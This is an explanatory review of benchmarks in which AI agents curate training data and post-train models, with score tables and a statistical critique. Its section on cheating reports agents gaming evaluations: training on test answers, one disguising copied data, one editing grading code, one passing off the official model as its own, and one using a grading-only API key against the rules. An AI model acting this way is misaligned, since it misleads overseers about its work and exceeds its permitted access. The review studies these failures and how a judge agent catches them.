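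To decontaminate the training data, the Hugging Face team removed examples with images that closely resembled test images, but didn't compare text. This is the opposite of the gap in Curation-Bench. More than half of the ScienceQA questions have no image, so the check couldn't catch leaks of those questions. The baseline came from the same pool and would have had the same leaks, but the agent could repeat some sources more than others.

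The agent hardly used the tool for generating new questions, which the team had expected to matter most. It calculated that eight GPUs would produce about 57,000 examples in a day, or 0.6% of a typical training list, too few to make a measurable difference. The team thought this was short-sighted and suggested that 2 million examples might have helped. At the measured speed of 12 seconds per image, generating that many would have taken about 6,700 GPU-hours, over half the total budget. The agent's decision looks reasonable for the project it was given, though it left a promising idea untested.

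The Hugging Face agent's successful changes were mostly to proportions, filtering, repetition and order. Adjusting a mixture is close to what is often labelled shallow in Curation-Bench, but here it improved on months of human work. The agent may have done better because it knew more before making each change. It had studied the data, the tests and the noise between checkpoints, and 38 hours of training per run made its results more reliable. In the ten-step session, Claude Code moved a few hundred examples at a time and had one short, noisy run to judge each change.

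## RSIBench-Data: agents creating training data from a model's failures

The Curation-Bench agents mostly chose among existing examples, and Hugging Face's agent hardly used its tool for generating new ones. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, July 2026), the agents' main job is to create examples. They start with a model that does badly on a test, and have to work out why, build training data to correct the weakness, and revise the data after seeing how the trained model does.

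This is ordinary work for a data team. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark of similar work, divides it into four steps: run the model on a benchmark, read the transcripts, write new tasks that target its failures, and check each task's difficulty and quality. AutoDataBench grades the tasks before any training, while RSIBench-Data grades the model after training.

"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or its successors. The main experiment covers only part of that, because the agents improve a separate and much weaker model.

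### One round, from data to checkpoint

The target model is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a base model with 35 billion parameters. For example, an agent that has to make it better at fixing software bugs starts with a description of the test, some records of the base model's attempts, and public collections of similar bugs such as SWE-smith and SWE-Gym.

The agent first decides what the target model needs to learn. It might find that the model edits the right file but never submits the fix. It then collects or writes practice tasks and obtains worked solutions to them. Meng and colleagues gave every agent the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to produce these solutions, so much of the agents' work is directing a strong model and selecting from its output. An agent can run the solutions against tests, drop the ones that fail, and choose which parts of each transcript the target model should imitate.

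The agent submits the examples along with a few permitted training settings, and fixed services handle training and evaluation. One service checks the format and fine-tunes the target model with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Another service runs the resulting checkpoint, or saved version of the model, on the test tasks and returns a score, the transcripts, the test outcomes, any errors and the cost. The agent reads these and either tries again or stops.

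In symbols, attempt t produces the checkpoint

M_t = Train(M0, D_t; c_t)

where M0 is the base model, D_t the data and c_t the settings. Every attempt starts from M0, so the agent can't improve the model simply by training the last checkpoint for longer. But because the agent controls some settings as well as the data, a gain can't be credited to the data alone, as it can in Curation-Bench.

After each round, the agent sees a selection score, which it uses to choose one checkpoint to submit. That checkpoint is then retested in fresh environments to produce the official score, which the agent doesn't see until the search is over.

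Agents may study the target model's failures on the test but may not train on the test's tasks, answers or transcripts. Meng and colleagues say the protocol enforces this separation, but they don't describe an audit like Curation-Bench's for copied or reworded text.

### Results on six tests

Four agents each worked on six tests. Two were Claude Code, with Opus 4.8 and with Sonnet 5, and two were Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol and with GPT-5.6 Terra. Each run had 16 hours and $500 for training and running the target model. Three of the tests are versions of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real bugs in software projects. The other three are Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics).

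These are the official scores, in percent:

| Test | Untrained | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

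Training raised the score in 20 of the 24 runs. The largest gain was on SWE-bench Verified, where the model's score rose from 12% to 46% after training on Opus 4.8's data.

Some of that gain probably comes from teaching the model to act as an agent rather than to program. A base model may be able to fix a bug but unable to call the harness's tools or submit its answer. Sonnet 5 raised the score on the same test to 35% with only 50 training records, which seems too few to teach much programming.

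In the other four runs, the model scored lower after training. Two were on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Opus 4.8's data lowered the score from 7% to 5%. That is a difference of only two bugs out of 100 and could easily be chance. The fall on GPQA Diamond from 61% to 52% with Sonnet 5's data is less likely to be chance. The untrained model was already fairly good at these questions, so training had less room to raise its score and more room to lower it.

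GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on four of the six tests. Its average was 32.6%, compared with 26% to 28% for the other agents and 18.5% for the untrained model. However, the Codex agents ran at "max" reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model thinks before acting), and the Claude Code agents ran only at "high". When Meng and colleagues repeated Sonnet 5's run on SWE-bench Verified at maximum effort, its official score rose from 35% to 52%, higher than any agent's in the table. In the repeat run, Sonnet 5 built a dataset of 149 records instead of 50, and its training costs rose from $182 to $402. This is only one pair of runs, but it is enough reason not to treat the table as a ranking of the models.

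Most runs used little of their budget. The median run lasted 6.6 hours and cost $63 in valid attempts, and the most expensive one in the table cost $364. A cheap run could still win, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on GPQA Diamond for about $10.

### Whether feedback improved the data

In 14 of the 24 runs, a later attempt had a higher selection score than the first valid one. Ten of the 14 were on GPQA Diamond, AIME and Terminal-Bench. On the three SWE-bench tests, the first valid attempt was the best in eight of 12 runs. One of those eight was Opus 4.8's run on SWE-bench Verified, which had the largest gain in the table, so feedback probably did not contribute to that gain.

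Meng and colleagues treat the 14 runs as evidence that agents can refine their strategies from feedback. But an agent that ignored all feedback would also beat its first attempt fairly often. If the scores of n attempts varied at random, the first would be the best with probability 1/n, and a later one would beat it with probability

1 − 1/n

which is 75% for four attempts and 80% for five. The runs had between two and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5. Leaving ties aside, chance alone should therefore produce a later winner in about 16 to 20 of the 24 runs, slightly more than the agents managed. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, make the general point that a strong final result may come from sampling many strategies rather than from learning between them.

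The second finding is that most runs that continued after first reaching their best selection score ended on a lower one. This happened in 18 of 23 such runs, and the other five only returned to the same score. Meng and colleagues conclude that agents don't consistently turn feedback into better data.

The conclusion may be right, but these counts are weak evidence for it. None of the 23 runs could have ended above its peak, because a higher score would itself have been the peak. A good researcher who tried a few more ideas after their best result, then stopped when none helped, would also tend to finish below that best and produce similar counts.

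In Sonnet 5's AIME run, none of the first eight valid attempts scored above 15%. The ninth scored 55%, the tenth 55.8%, and the later ones between 47.5% and 55.8%. Random variation wouldn't put all the weak attempts first, so the agent had evidently found a much better approach, although the scores don't show which change was responsible. The eight weak attempts suggest that the agent spent most of the run adjusting something that didn't matter.

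In the Terminal-Bench runs, GPT-5.6 Terra reached its best selection score after spending $90, then spent another $97 on revisions that didn't beat it. Sonnet 5 reached its best score at $75 and spent another $82.

Agents limited the damage by keeping their best checkpoint. In all 12 runs on GPQA Diamond, AIME and Terminal-Bench, they submitted a checkpoint with the highest selection score they had seen. One good dataset is therefore enough for a good submission, even if many bad ones follow it, but keeping the best checkpoint doesn't improve how agents create the next dataset. An agent that can't predict which changes will help still has to do a training run to test each one.

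As in Curation-Bench, choosing the highest score favours lucky results. Sonnet 5's best checkpoint on GPQA Diamond had a selection score of 64%, an apparent improvement on the untrained model's 61%, but scored only 52% on the same questions in the official test. Sometimes the official score was higher, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's AIME checkpoint, which went from 48.3% to 53.3%. Across the 12 runs, the two scores differed by 3.9 points on average. The median improvement during the search on GPQA Diamond was only 4.0 points, so much of it may not have been real.

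### What the better datasets had in common

Meng and colleagues also looked for the decisions that separated strong attempts from weak ones. The biggest contrast was in how much of a transcript the target model was trained to imitate. On SWE-bench Verified, the model had a selection score of 39% when trained on final actions, but 8% when trained on every turn, which was below the untrained model's score. This is possibly because a transcript of a successful fix also contains wrong guesses and dead ends, which the model would learn too. Training settings also changed between these attempts, so the choice of turns may not fully explain the difference.

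GPT-5.6 Sol followed the evidence more closely in its run on SWE-bench Pro. It began with transcripts of successful repairs, which gave a score of 3%. After reading the failures, it added examples of checking the final edit and submitting it, and the score rose to 8% over the next attempts. It then tried invented endings in which the model declares the task finished, and the score slipped to 7%. With endings taken from real submissions, the score reached 9%. The step from 7% to 9% is only two bugs in 100, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but the overall rise from 3% to 9% is more convincing.

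The stronger runs also tended to use checks that didn't rely on a model to grade its own work. For AIME, agents filtered problems by whether separate answers agreed. For the terminal tasks, they ran the solutions and recorded which ones worked.

### Kimi K2.6 trains its own model

Meng and colleagues ran one exploratory experiment that comes closer to self-improvement. Kimi K2.6 was both the agent, running in Claude Code, and the target model. Unlike the Qwen base model, it had already been through post-training, and it solved 33% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Pro without any help. The agent used 12.3 of its 20 hours and about $739 of its $2,000 budget.

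| Attempt | What the agent trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 successful SWE-smith transcripts, with a high learning rate | Stopped early, not tested |
| 2 | The same recipe, cut from 1,000 steps to 200 | 8% |
| 3 | 300 short transcripts built from known correct fixes | 10% |
| 4 | Longer transcripts, a lower learning rate and a smaller adapter | 21% |
| 5 | 10 of the untrained model's own successful transcripts | 16% |
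| 6 | One 39-token example for a single, tiny step | 22% |
| 7 | 300 transcripts again, with a different format for tool calls | 21% |

The second attempt failed because of a conversion error. A bug-fixing transcript alternates between a model's commands and their results, but the agent's conversion script had dropped the results, so the target model learned to issue commands without seeing what the previous ones had done. The agent found the error only after training and testing the model. An engineer who read a few converted examples before training would probably have noticed it.

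With the results restored, the agent switched to another source, SWE-Gym, and eventually reached a score of 21% with longer transcripts. It had also changed the learning rate and the adapter size at the same time, so it couldn't know which change had helped. It then trained the model on ten of the model's own successes. This was reasonable, since they were at least in a style the model could reproduce, but they covered too narrow a range of bugs, and the score fell.

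For its sixth attempt, the agent tested whether training itself was doing the harm by making an adapter that changed almost nothing. This left the model in effect untrained, but it scored 22%, the highest of all, so the agent submitted it after more than half a day of data engineering.

Meng and colleagues attribute the failure to the target model's existing skill and the agent's limited ability as a researcher. The sixth attempt suggests that a difference in how the services run a model with an adapter might also have lowered the scores. Its adapter changed almost nothing, so it should have scored about the same as the untrained model, yet it solved 11 fewer tasks. Chance might account for some of that gap. If the gap came from the services, the 21% from the fourth and seventh attempts would mean that the data did no harm, rather than that it reduced the model's ability by a third. Running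 the untrained model and the near-empty adapter several times each would help settle this.

### Selection and testing on the same tasks

Each result in the main table comes from one run, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need repeated trials to measure how stable the results are. Four of the six tests also use subsets of only 100 tasks, which adds sampling error.

RSIBench-Data also acknowledges a more basic limit: the selection score and the official score use the same tasks. The second test therefore shows whether a checkpoint can repeat its performance, but not whether it can solve new problems. An agent that has read the target model's failures on 100 particular bugs can build training data around those bugs without copying any of them, and some of the resulting gain may not carry over to other bugs.

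Ding and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, designed their October 2026 experiments to avoid this. They show the agents scores on one set of problems during the search, then evaluate the chosen checkpoint on other tests without showing the agents the results. When an agent chose mathematics examples for fine-tuning, the model solved 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 tries, compared with 43.3% for a random choice, a difference of four problems out of 30. On the four tests the agent hadn't seen, the average rose from 59.7% to 65.6%, so at least part of the improvement carried over.

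An improvement doesn't always carry over so well to other tests. In one of Ding and colleagues' reward-design searches, the chosen reward raised the score on the problems used for selection to 52.4%, from 49.0% with a reward for correct answers alone. On MATH-500, a similar test that the agents hadn't seen, the score fell from 46.8% to 42.0%, although it rose on two harder tests. Scores on RSIBench-Data couldn't reveal a trade-off like this.

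Damage to other skills would also go undetected, because each run targets a single test. A checkpoint that became better at fixing bugs might have become worse at mathematics. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) addresses this by having agents improve a model in several domains at once and checking the result on separate tests of generalisation.

### Data engineering for specialist models

Two months before RSIBench-Data, *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization* (Luo, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result. The team, which includes the zjunlp group at Zhejiang University, had agents plan, generate and repeatedly revise training data for specialised domains, guided by the trained model's performance. The task resembles RSIBench-Data's, but the aim is a specialist model and the agent runs the whole data pipeline. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the target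 model improved by 57.29%.

That figure is a relative gain, so it depends heavily on the starting score. Going from 20% to 31.5% is an improvement of about 57%, and so is going from 50% to 78.6%. By the same measure, the best RSIBench-Data agents improved the Qwen model by 283% on SWE-bench Verified, 78% on AIME and 7% on GPQA Diamond. Luo and colleagues' result falls well within that range, and they used an older model than any of the four agents in Meng and colleagues' main experiment.

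## PostTrainBench: agents doing the whole of post-training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) has agents do all of post-training, including the training itself, which fixed services did in RSIBench-Data. Each agent gets a base model, one test to improve on, a single H100 GPU and ten hours, but no starter code, data or suggested settings. It can search the web, download or write training data, and train however it likes, as long as it submits a model at the end.

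The few rules forbid the agent from training on the test's questions or answers, altering the grading script, or starting from any model other than the one supplied. The agent may run the grading script as often as it likes, so here too it picks its final model using the same test used to grade that model.

### Twenty-eight pairs and one score

The benchmark pairs four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven tests, for a total of 28 tasks. The human reference point for each base model is the instruction-tuned version that its developer post-trained and released.

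| Test | What the trained model has to do | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 27.5 | 0.227 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options | 27.7 | 0.225 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Give health advice over several turns | 33.8 | 0.184 |
| HumanEval | Complete short Python functions | 58.7 | 0.106 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths word problems | 66.6 | 0.094 |
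| Arena-Hard (writing) | Write better creative pieces than a reference model | 68.9 | 0.090 |
| BFCL | Turn a request into an exact function call | 83.5 | 0.075 |

The gap is the official models' average score on a test minus the untrained models' average. The weight of test i is the inverse of its gap, scaled so that the seven weights add up to 1:

w_i = (1 / gap_i) / (1 / gap_1 + … + 1 / gap_7)

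A point on AIME therefore counts three times as much as a point on BFCL. Rank and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to harder tests, but it also means that closing the whole gap on any test adds the same amount to the score, about 6.2 points. The weighted average is the floor-and-ceiling score from TRACES on a different scale, with the untrained models at 7.5 instead of 0 and the official models at 51.1 instead of 1.

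### The first results

The best agent in the original paper was Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2%. On the floor-and-ceiling scale, it closed 36% of the gap:

(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
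| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Even 36% overstates the agent's achievement, because the untrained models score lower than they could. The grading script prompts them as if they were already chatbots, and they often put the answer in the wrong format. They average 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. When Rank and colleagues instead put a few solved examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format, the average rose to 18.1% without any training.

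The two middle columns show that the agent contributed almost nothing outside BFCL. If BFCL is left out of the weighted sum, Opus 4.6 gets 17.5 points and the untrained models with examples get 18.0. About a quarter of the agent's gain over the untrained models came from raising their GPQA score from 8.5% to roughly chance. The researchers expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

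Four other agents scored between 19.7% and 21.6%. Repeated runs of the leading agents varied by one to three points, so their ranking is uncertain. The improvement between model releases was larger than this variation. Claude Code scored 9.9% with Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 17.1% with Opus 4.5, released that November.

### When a specialist beats the official model

In a few pairs of base model and benchmark, an agent's model beat the official one. Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's own version. An agent also got SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, against 84%, and Gemma to 33% on GPQA, against 31%. The GPQA gap is about nine questions out of 448, which chance could easily produce, though Rank and colleagues call the result substantial.

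The BFCL results are large enough to be real. The agent had a narrower goal than Google, which helps explain how it did so well without the expert teams and thousands of GPU-hours that official post-training takes. It only had to improve on one test and could sacrifice everything else. Google was training a general assistant that had to hold conversations, write code, work in many languages and refuse dangerous requests, and its engineers had no reason to give up any of that for a few more correct function calls. The version of BFCL used here also needs only a single call with the right arguments, and a small model can learn such a narrow, rigid format from examples in a few hours.

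The official BFCL scores fit this explanation. They are 67% for Gemma, 84% for SmolLM3 (which Hugging Face trained specifically to use tools) and 94% to 95% for the two Qwen models. Agents' successful runs score around 90% whichever model they start from. How an agent's score compares with the developer's therefore depends mostly on how much the developer cared about function calling.

So the official models show that a model of this size can reach a given score on all seven tests at once, but they don't measure what an engineer would achieve on the agent's task. The comparison is too hard on the agents because the developers had far more computing power and time, and too easy because the developers were aiming at a broader target. It is unclear how far these biases offset each other. A direct comparison would give an engineer one GPU, ten hours and one test, but Rank and colleagues report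 no such attempts. They also report no scores for the agents' models on the other six tests, which would show how much general ability the models lost by specialising.

### Newer agents

*TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper about a system built to do better on the benchmark, collects more recent results from the public leaderboard. These are weighted averages over the seven tests:

| Base model | Untrained | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official model |
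|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7 | 29.2 | 34.9 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.3 | 38.8 | 41.2 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.5 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.6 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 46.6 |
| Average | 7.5 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of the gap, nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6 had. This time format alone can't explain the gain, because the agent's models did much better than the untrained models given examples on nearly every test. They averaged 64% on HumanEval, where GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B scored 83%, above the official model's 77%.

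Progress was slowest on tasks that require a model to gain a new ability rather than learn a new format. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained averaged 7.5% on AIME and 26% on creative writing, compared with 29.2% and 70% for the official models.

The ranking of the agents is less certain than the averages suggest, because runs on BFCL tend to either succeed or fail completely. Opus 4.8 scored 91% on it with Qwen3-1.7B but 0% with Qwen3-4B, the same as the untrained model. With the other two base models it averaged about 50%, which looks like a mixture of good runs and complete failures. A run receives the untrained model's score if the submission is worse than the base model or if the agent cheated, and the published averages don't show which happened. If Opus 4.8 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on BFCL, its overall score would have been 36.4, level with Sol's. Kimi K3, which scored 10% on BFCL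 and 32.0 overall, would have been ahead of both if it had also matched Sol on BFCL.

### What agents did with ten hours

Many agents didn't use the full ten hours. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex, at its medium reasoning setting, stopped after 53 minutes on average. At the high setting it worked for 99 minutes, and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, agents reached 10% to 12% within an hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth. Longer runs generally scored higher within the same harness, though that doesn't prove forcing an agent to continue would help. The researchers tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often quit before the tenth hour anyway.

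All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort on the data, the settings and the format of the answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning and with a simple reward for a correct answer. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. In Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues also saw agents prefer to adjust a familiar approach.

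In one published session, Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent first confirmed that, before training, the model solved none of 20 sampled problems. It then found a public collection of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove anything that looked like a HumanEval problem, and started training for two passes over 203,178 examples. Nearly six hours later, the run hit a time limit with 38% of the steps done.

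At that point the log showed an estimated nine hours remaining, so the whole run would have taken almost 15 hours, and the task's limit was ten. An engineer would have timed a few hundred steps, estimated the total and cut the dataset within minutes. The agent worked out that the run was too long only after it had failed. It then trained on 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file that stopped the model from loading, and scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it did another run on 30,000 examples, for a final score of 37.3%. The official model scores about 70%. The session cost $4.62 in model calls, plus up to $30 for the GPU.

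The harness made a big difference for some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex. In OpenCode, an open-source harness, it scored 7.7%, which is barely better than doing nothing. Opus 4.5 scored 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode.

### TrainExplorer: planning from papers and changing one thing at a time

These agents settle on one strategy too early, and they change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer tries to correct both problems.

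For the first problem, its developers compiled a library of more than 300 papers on training and data. Before any training starts, a planning agent searches short summaries, opens the relevant entries, and lists candidate strategies. For the second, the system splits data preparation and training into separate components. One agent picks an earlier attempt and proposes a change to a single component, another writes and runs the code, and a third compares the result with the earlier attempt and records the lesson.

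All of these agents ran on GLM-5.2. Claude Code on its own scored 31.7. TrainExplorer scored 39.0, the highest in its comparison and 72% of the way to the official models' score. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

The tests of the separate parts, on Qwen3-1.7B only, suggest that the two ideas need each other:

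| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33.0 |
| TrainExplorer without planning | 32.5 |
| TrainExplorer without single changes | 34.2 |
| Full TrainExplorer | 37.8 |

Without a list of strategies to choose from, an agent that changed one thing at a time did no better than plain Claude Code. That makes sense because careful experiments help little if they all test versions of the same idea. But differences of about a point are within the run-to-run variation that Rank and colleagues measured, so the smaller comparisons here are weak evidence.

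About 45% of TrainExplorer's overall lead over Claude Code comes from BFCL, where it averaged 92% and Claude Code averaged 48%. Claude Code scored 94% with Qwen3-1.7B but only 31% to 35% with the other three models. Those three scores are what you'd get if one run in three succeeded and the other two were scored as untrained. Much of the lead may therefore come from avoiding failed or disqualified runs rather than from finding better recipes. *TrainExplorer* doesn't say whether a judge checked its runs for cheating, which matters because other agents have often cheated on this test.

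The rest of the lead is spread over the other six tests, so there's probably a real improvement too. In the paper, the best AIME score during the search rises from 13% after five hours to 33% after ten. But the system selects its best model on the test itself, then grades that model three more times. None of its final AIME averages was above 27%, so some of the late improvement was apparently luck.

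### RSI-Dojo: training the agent itself

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be better at post-training, rather than giving it a better harness.

That requires many practice tasks. An automatic pipeline collected papers from seven conferences and tasks from an evaluation library, and an agent screened them for usable datasets and tests. This left 547 candidates, and the pipeline got 315 of them running. Gao and colleagues then dropped tests that gave unstable scores or failed to separate a weak model from a strong one by at least ten points. The remaining 281 tasks make up RSI-Dojo.

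Frontier models then attempted the tasks with extra advice about common mistakes, some of them basic. Agents often failed to set up training so that the base model learned when to end its answer, and the trained model kept generating text. Others trained on far too few examples. In samples of 100 sessions each, the advice reduced failures to stop from 23 to 14 and cases of too little data from 22 to 3.

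The researchers discarded sessions that still contained such mistakes, involved cheating or didn't improve the target model, then fine-tuned two open models to imitate the remaining 324. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 7.7 to 16.5 on PostTrainBench. The larger, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 13.1 to 30.0, about level with GLM-5.2 (29.5) and slightly above GPT-5.5 (27.8) in the same set-up. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher still, at 36.4.

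Most of the larger model's gain seems to come from greater reliability. Before training, it completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 tasks and ended with an improved model in 11. After training, it completed a run in all 28 and ended with an improved model in 26. The share of its attempts that beat its previous best rose more modestly, from 25% to 35%. That share was 21% for GPT-5.5, which made three times as many attempts, and 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

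Gao and colleagues also made the task easier than the original. They gave every agent a harness with written training workflows and downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other models had used in published PostTrainBench sessions. Finding good data is a large part of an engineer's work, but the help probably made little difference to a strong agent, since GPT-5.5 scored almost the same here as on the official leaderboard (27.2).

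The trained model stayed weak on AIME and creative writing. Its teachers had rarely improved anything on hard maths tasks, so the filter left few examples to learn from. On creative writing, the biggest gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger model's answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model this way in ten of its 28 tasks, GLM-5.2 in two, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in none. The rules allow distillation from models that run on the agent's own machine. Engineers often do this too, but part of a score may then reflect the larger model's ability and the agent's decision to use it.

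### Cheating and how the judge handled it

In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent edited the grading code to raise its score, and another downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added a judge agent running GPT-5.1 Codex, which reads the code from each run and decides whether the agent trained on test data or used a forbidden model. If it finds either, the run receives the untrained model's score, the lowest on the scale.

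The judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five of the agents added in a later round of testing. Opus 4.6 had 12 of these cases in 84 runs (14%), including eight on HumanEval. It had only 12 HumanEval runs, so if each flag was for a separate run, two-thirds of those runs were void and its low average on that test is a poor measure of its ability. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

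The cases fall into a few kinds:

- Agents trained directly on the test's questions and answers, or copied them into data that they labelled as synthetic. In one case, Opus 4.6 tried to disguise the copies.
- Some agents used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the test.
- Others studied particular test questions or grading criteria and wrote training data to match.
- Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own after its attempts at training had failed, and admitted this in a comment in its code.
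- GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an OpenAI key, supplied only for grading, to generate training data.

Not all of this is deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data, with three of the four base models, but the public copy of that dataset labels the test questions as training data, so an engineer in a hurry could make the same mistake. The same agent also produced the paper's best-known success, the 89% on BFCL. Runs that the judge catches get the untrained score, so the 89% run presumably passed. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 95% with the same base model.

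Using the key was a clearer violation. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that the rules forbade using the key for this purpose and switched to public data. After several hours of failed training, it used the key anyway, without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context by then. They found only this one instance. The judge's published instructions cover test data and forbidden models but not the key, so they gave the judge no grounds for voiding the run. Gao and colleagues cite two later versions of the benchmark, one from July 2026 meant to make reward hacking harder and one from September with separate rules for judging the use of outside models.

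The evidence that more capable agents cheat more is weak. Rank and colleagues see a link because the highest-scoring agent, Opus 4.6, was also flagged most often, but it had three runs per task, while many weaker agents had one. Kimi K2.5, near the bottom of the ranking, cheated on four different tests in what appear to be 28 runs. That is a rate of at least 14%, no lower than Opus 4.6's. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and was never flagged.

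The counts also depend on what the judge treats as a violation. It is instructed to count unclear cases of overlap as violations, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may produce both false positives and false negatives. They classify writing training data to target specific test failures as contamination, whereas agents in RSIBench-Data are asked to do this.

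## InnovatorBench and Agent² RL-Bench: designing rewards and reinforcement learning

On PostTrainBench, agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and the few that tried reinforcement learning used a simple reward for correct answers. InnovatorBench and Agent² RL-Bench test reinforcement learning more directly. InnovatorBench has two tasks in which the agent designs the reward, and Agent² RL-Bench has tasks in which the agent builds a training loop that lets a model learn from its own actions.

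### How a reward goes wrong

Suppose an engineer is training a small model to solve maths problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.1 for putting the answer in a box where a program can find it. According to the *Agentic RL Tutorial*, DeepSeek's R1 models learned from a similar mix of rewards for correctness and format. The engineer also wants more detailed reasoning, so they add 0.001 for every word.

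| Answer | Correctness | Box | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 words | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, 1,500 words | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The long wrong answer gets a higher reward, so training teaches the model to ramble. Subtracting 0.001 per word instead teaches it to guess on hard problems. If the model needs 400 words to attempt a problem and gets it right 20% of the time, an attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1, while a one-word guess in a box gets about 0.1.

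Making the extra term small doesn't always make it harmless. In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and learns from how they compare. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the model writes eight answers, all wrong, and puts four of them in boxes. The boxed answers have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if four had been right and four wrong. Cutting the bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. So on problems the model can't yet solve, it learns only to box its answers. Giving the bonus only to correct answers would avoid this.

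More elaborate rewards can fail too. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that frequent rewards for prediction caused agents' GRPO training to collapse. The title refers to an old puzzle about a creature that wants only to predict what it will sense next, and so would prefer to stay in a dark room, where its sensations are easy to predict.

A benchmark can expose such mistakes by training a model with the agent's reward and then testing the model on a separate measure. InnovatorBench does this, but the verifier-authoring task in TRACES involves no training.

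### InnovatorBench: rediscovering published methods

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built the 20 tasks in *InnovatorBench* from recent papers on language models. They count 14 papers, though their task list includes 15. For most tasks, they removed the main idea and the version history from the paper's code and left the rest working. The agent has to find its own method that does at least as well as the original.

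| Task type | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 4 | Build a medical English–Tamil translation dataset |
| Data filtering | 3 | Choose 800 maths problems out of 10,000 for training |
| Data augmentation | 5 | Enrich science questions with reasoning |
| Loss design | 3 | Change GRPO so that the model keeps exploring |
| Reward design | 2 | Write a reward for a model that answers questions with a search engine |
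| Scaffold construction | 3 | Write a program that has GPT-4o solve geometry problems |

The other reward task is about training a vision-language model to choose the right action on a screen.

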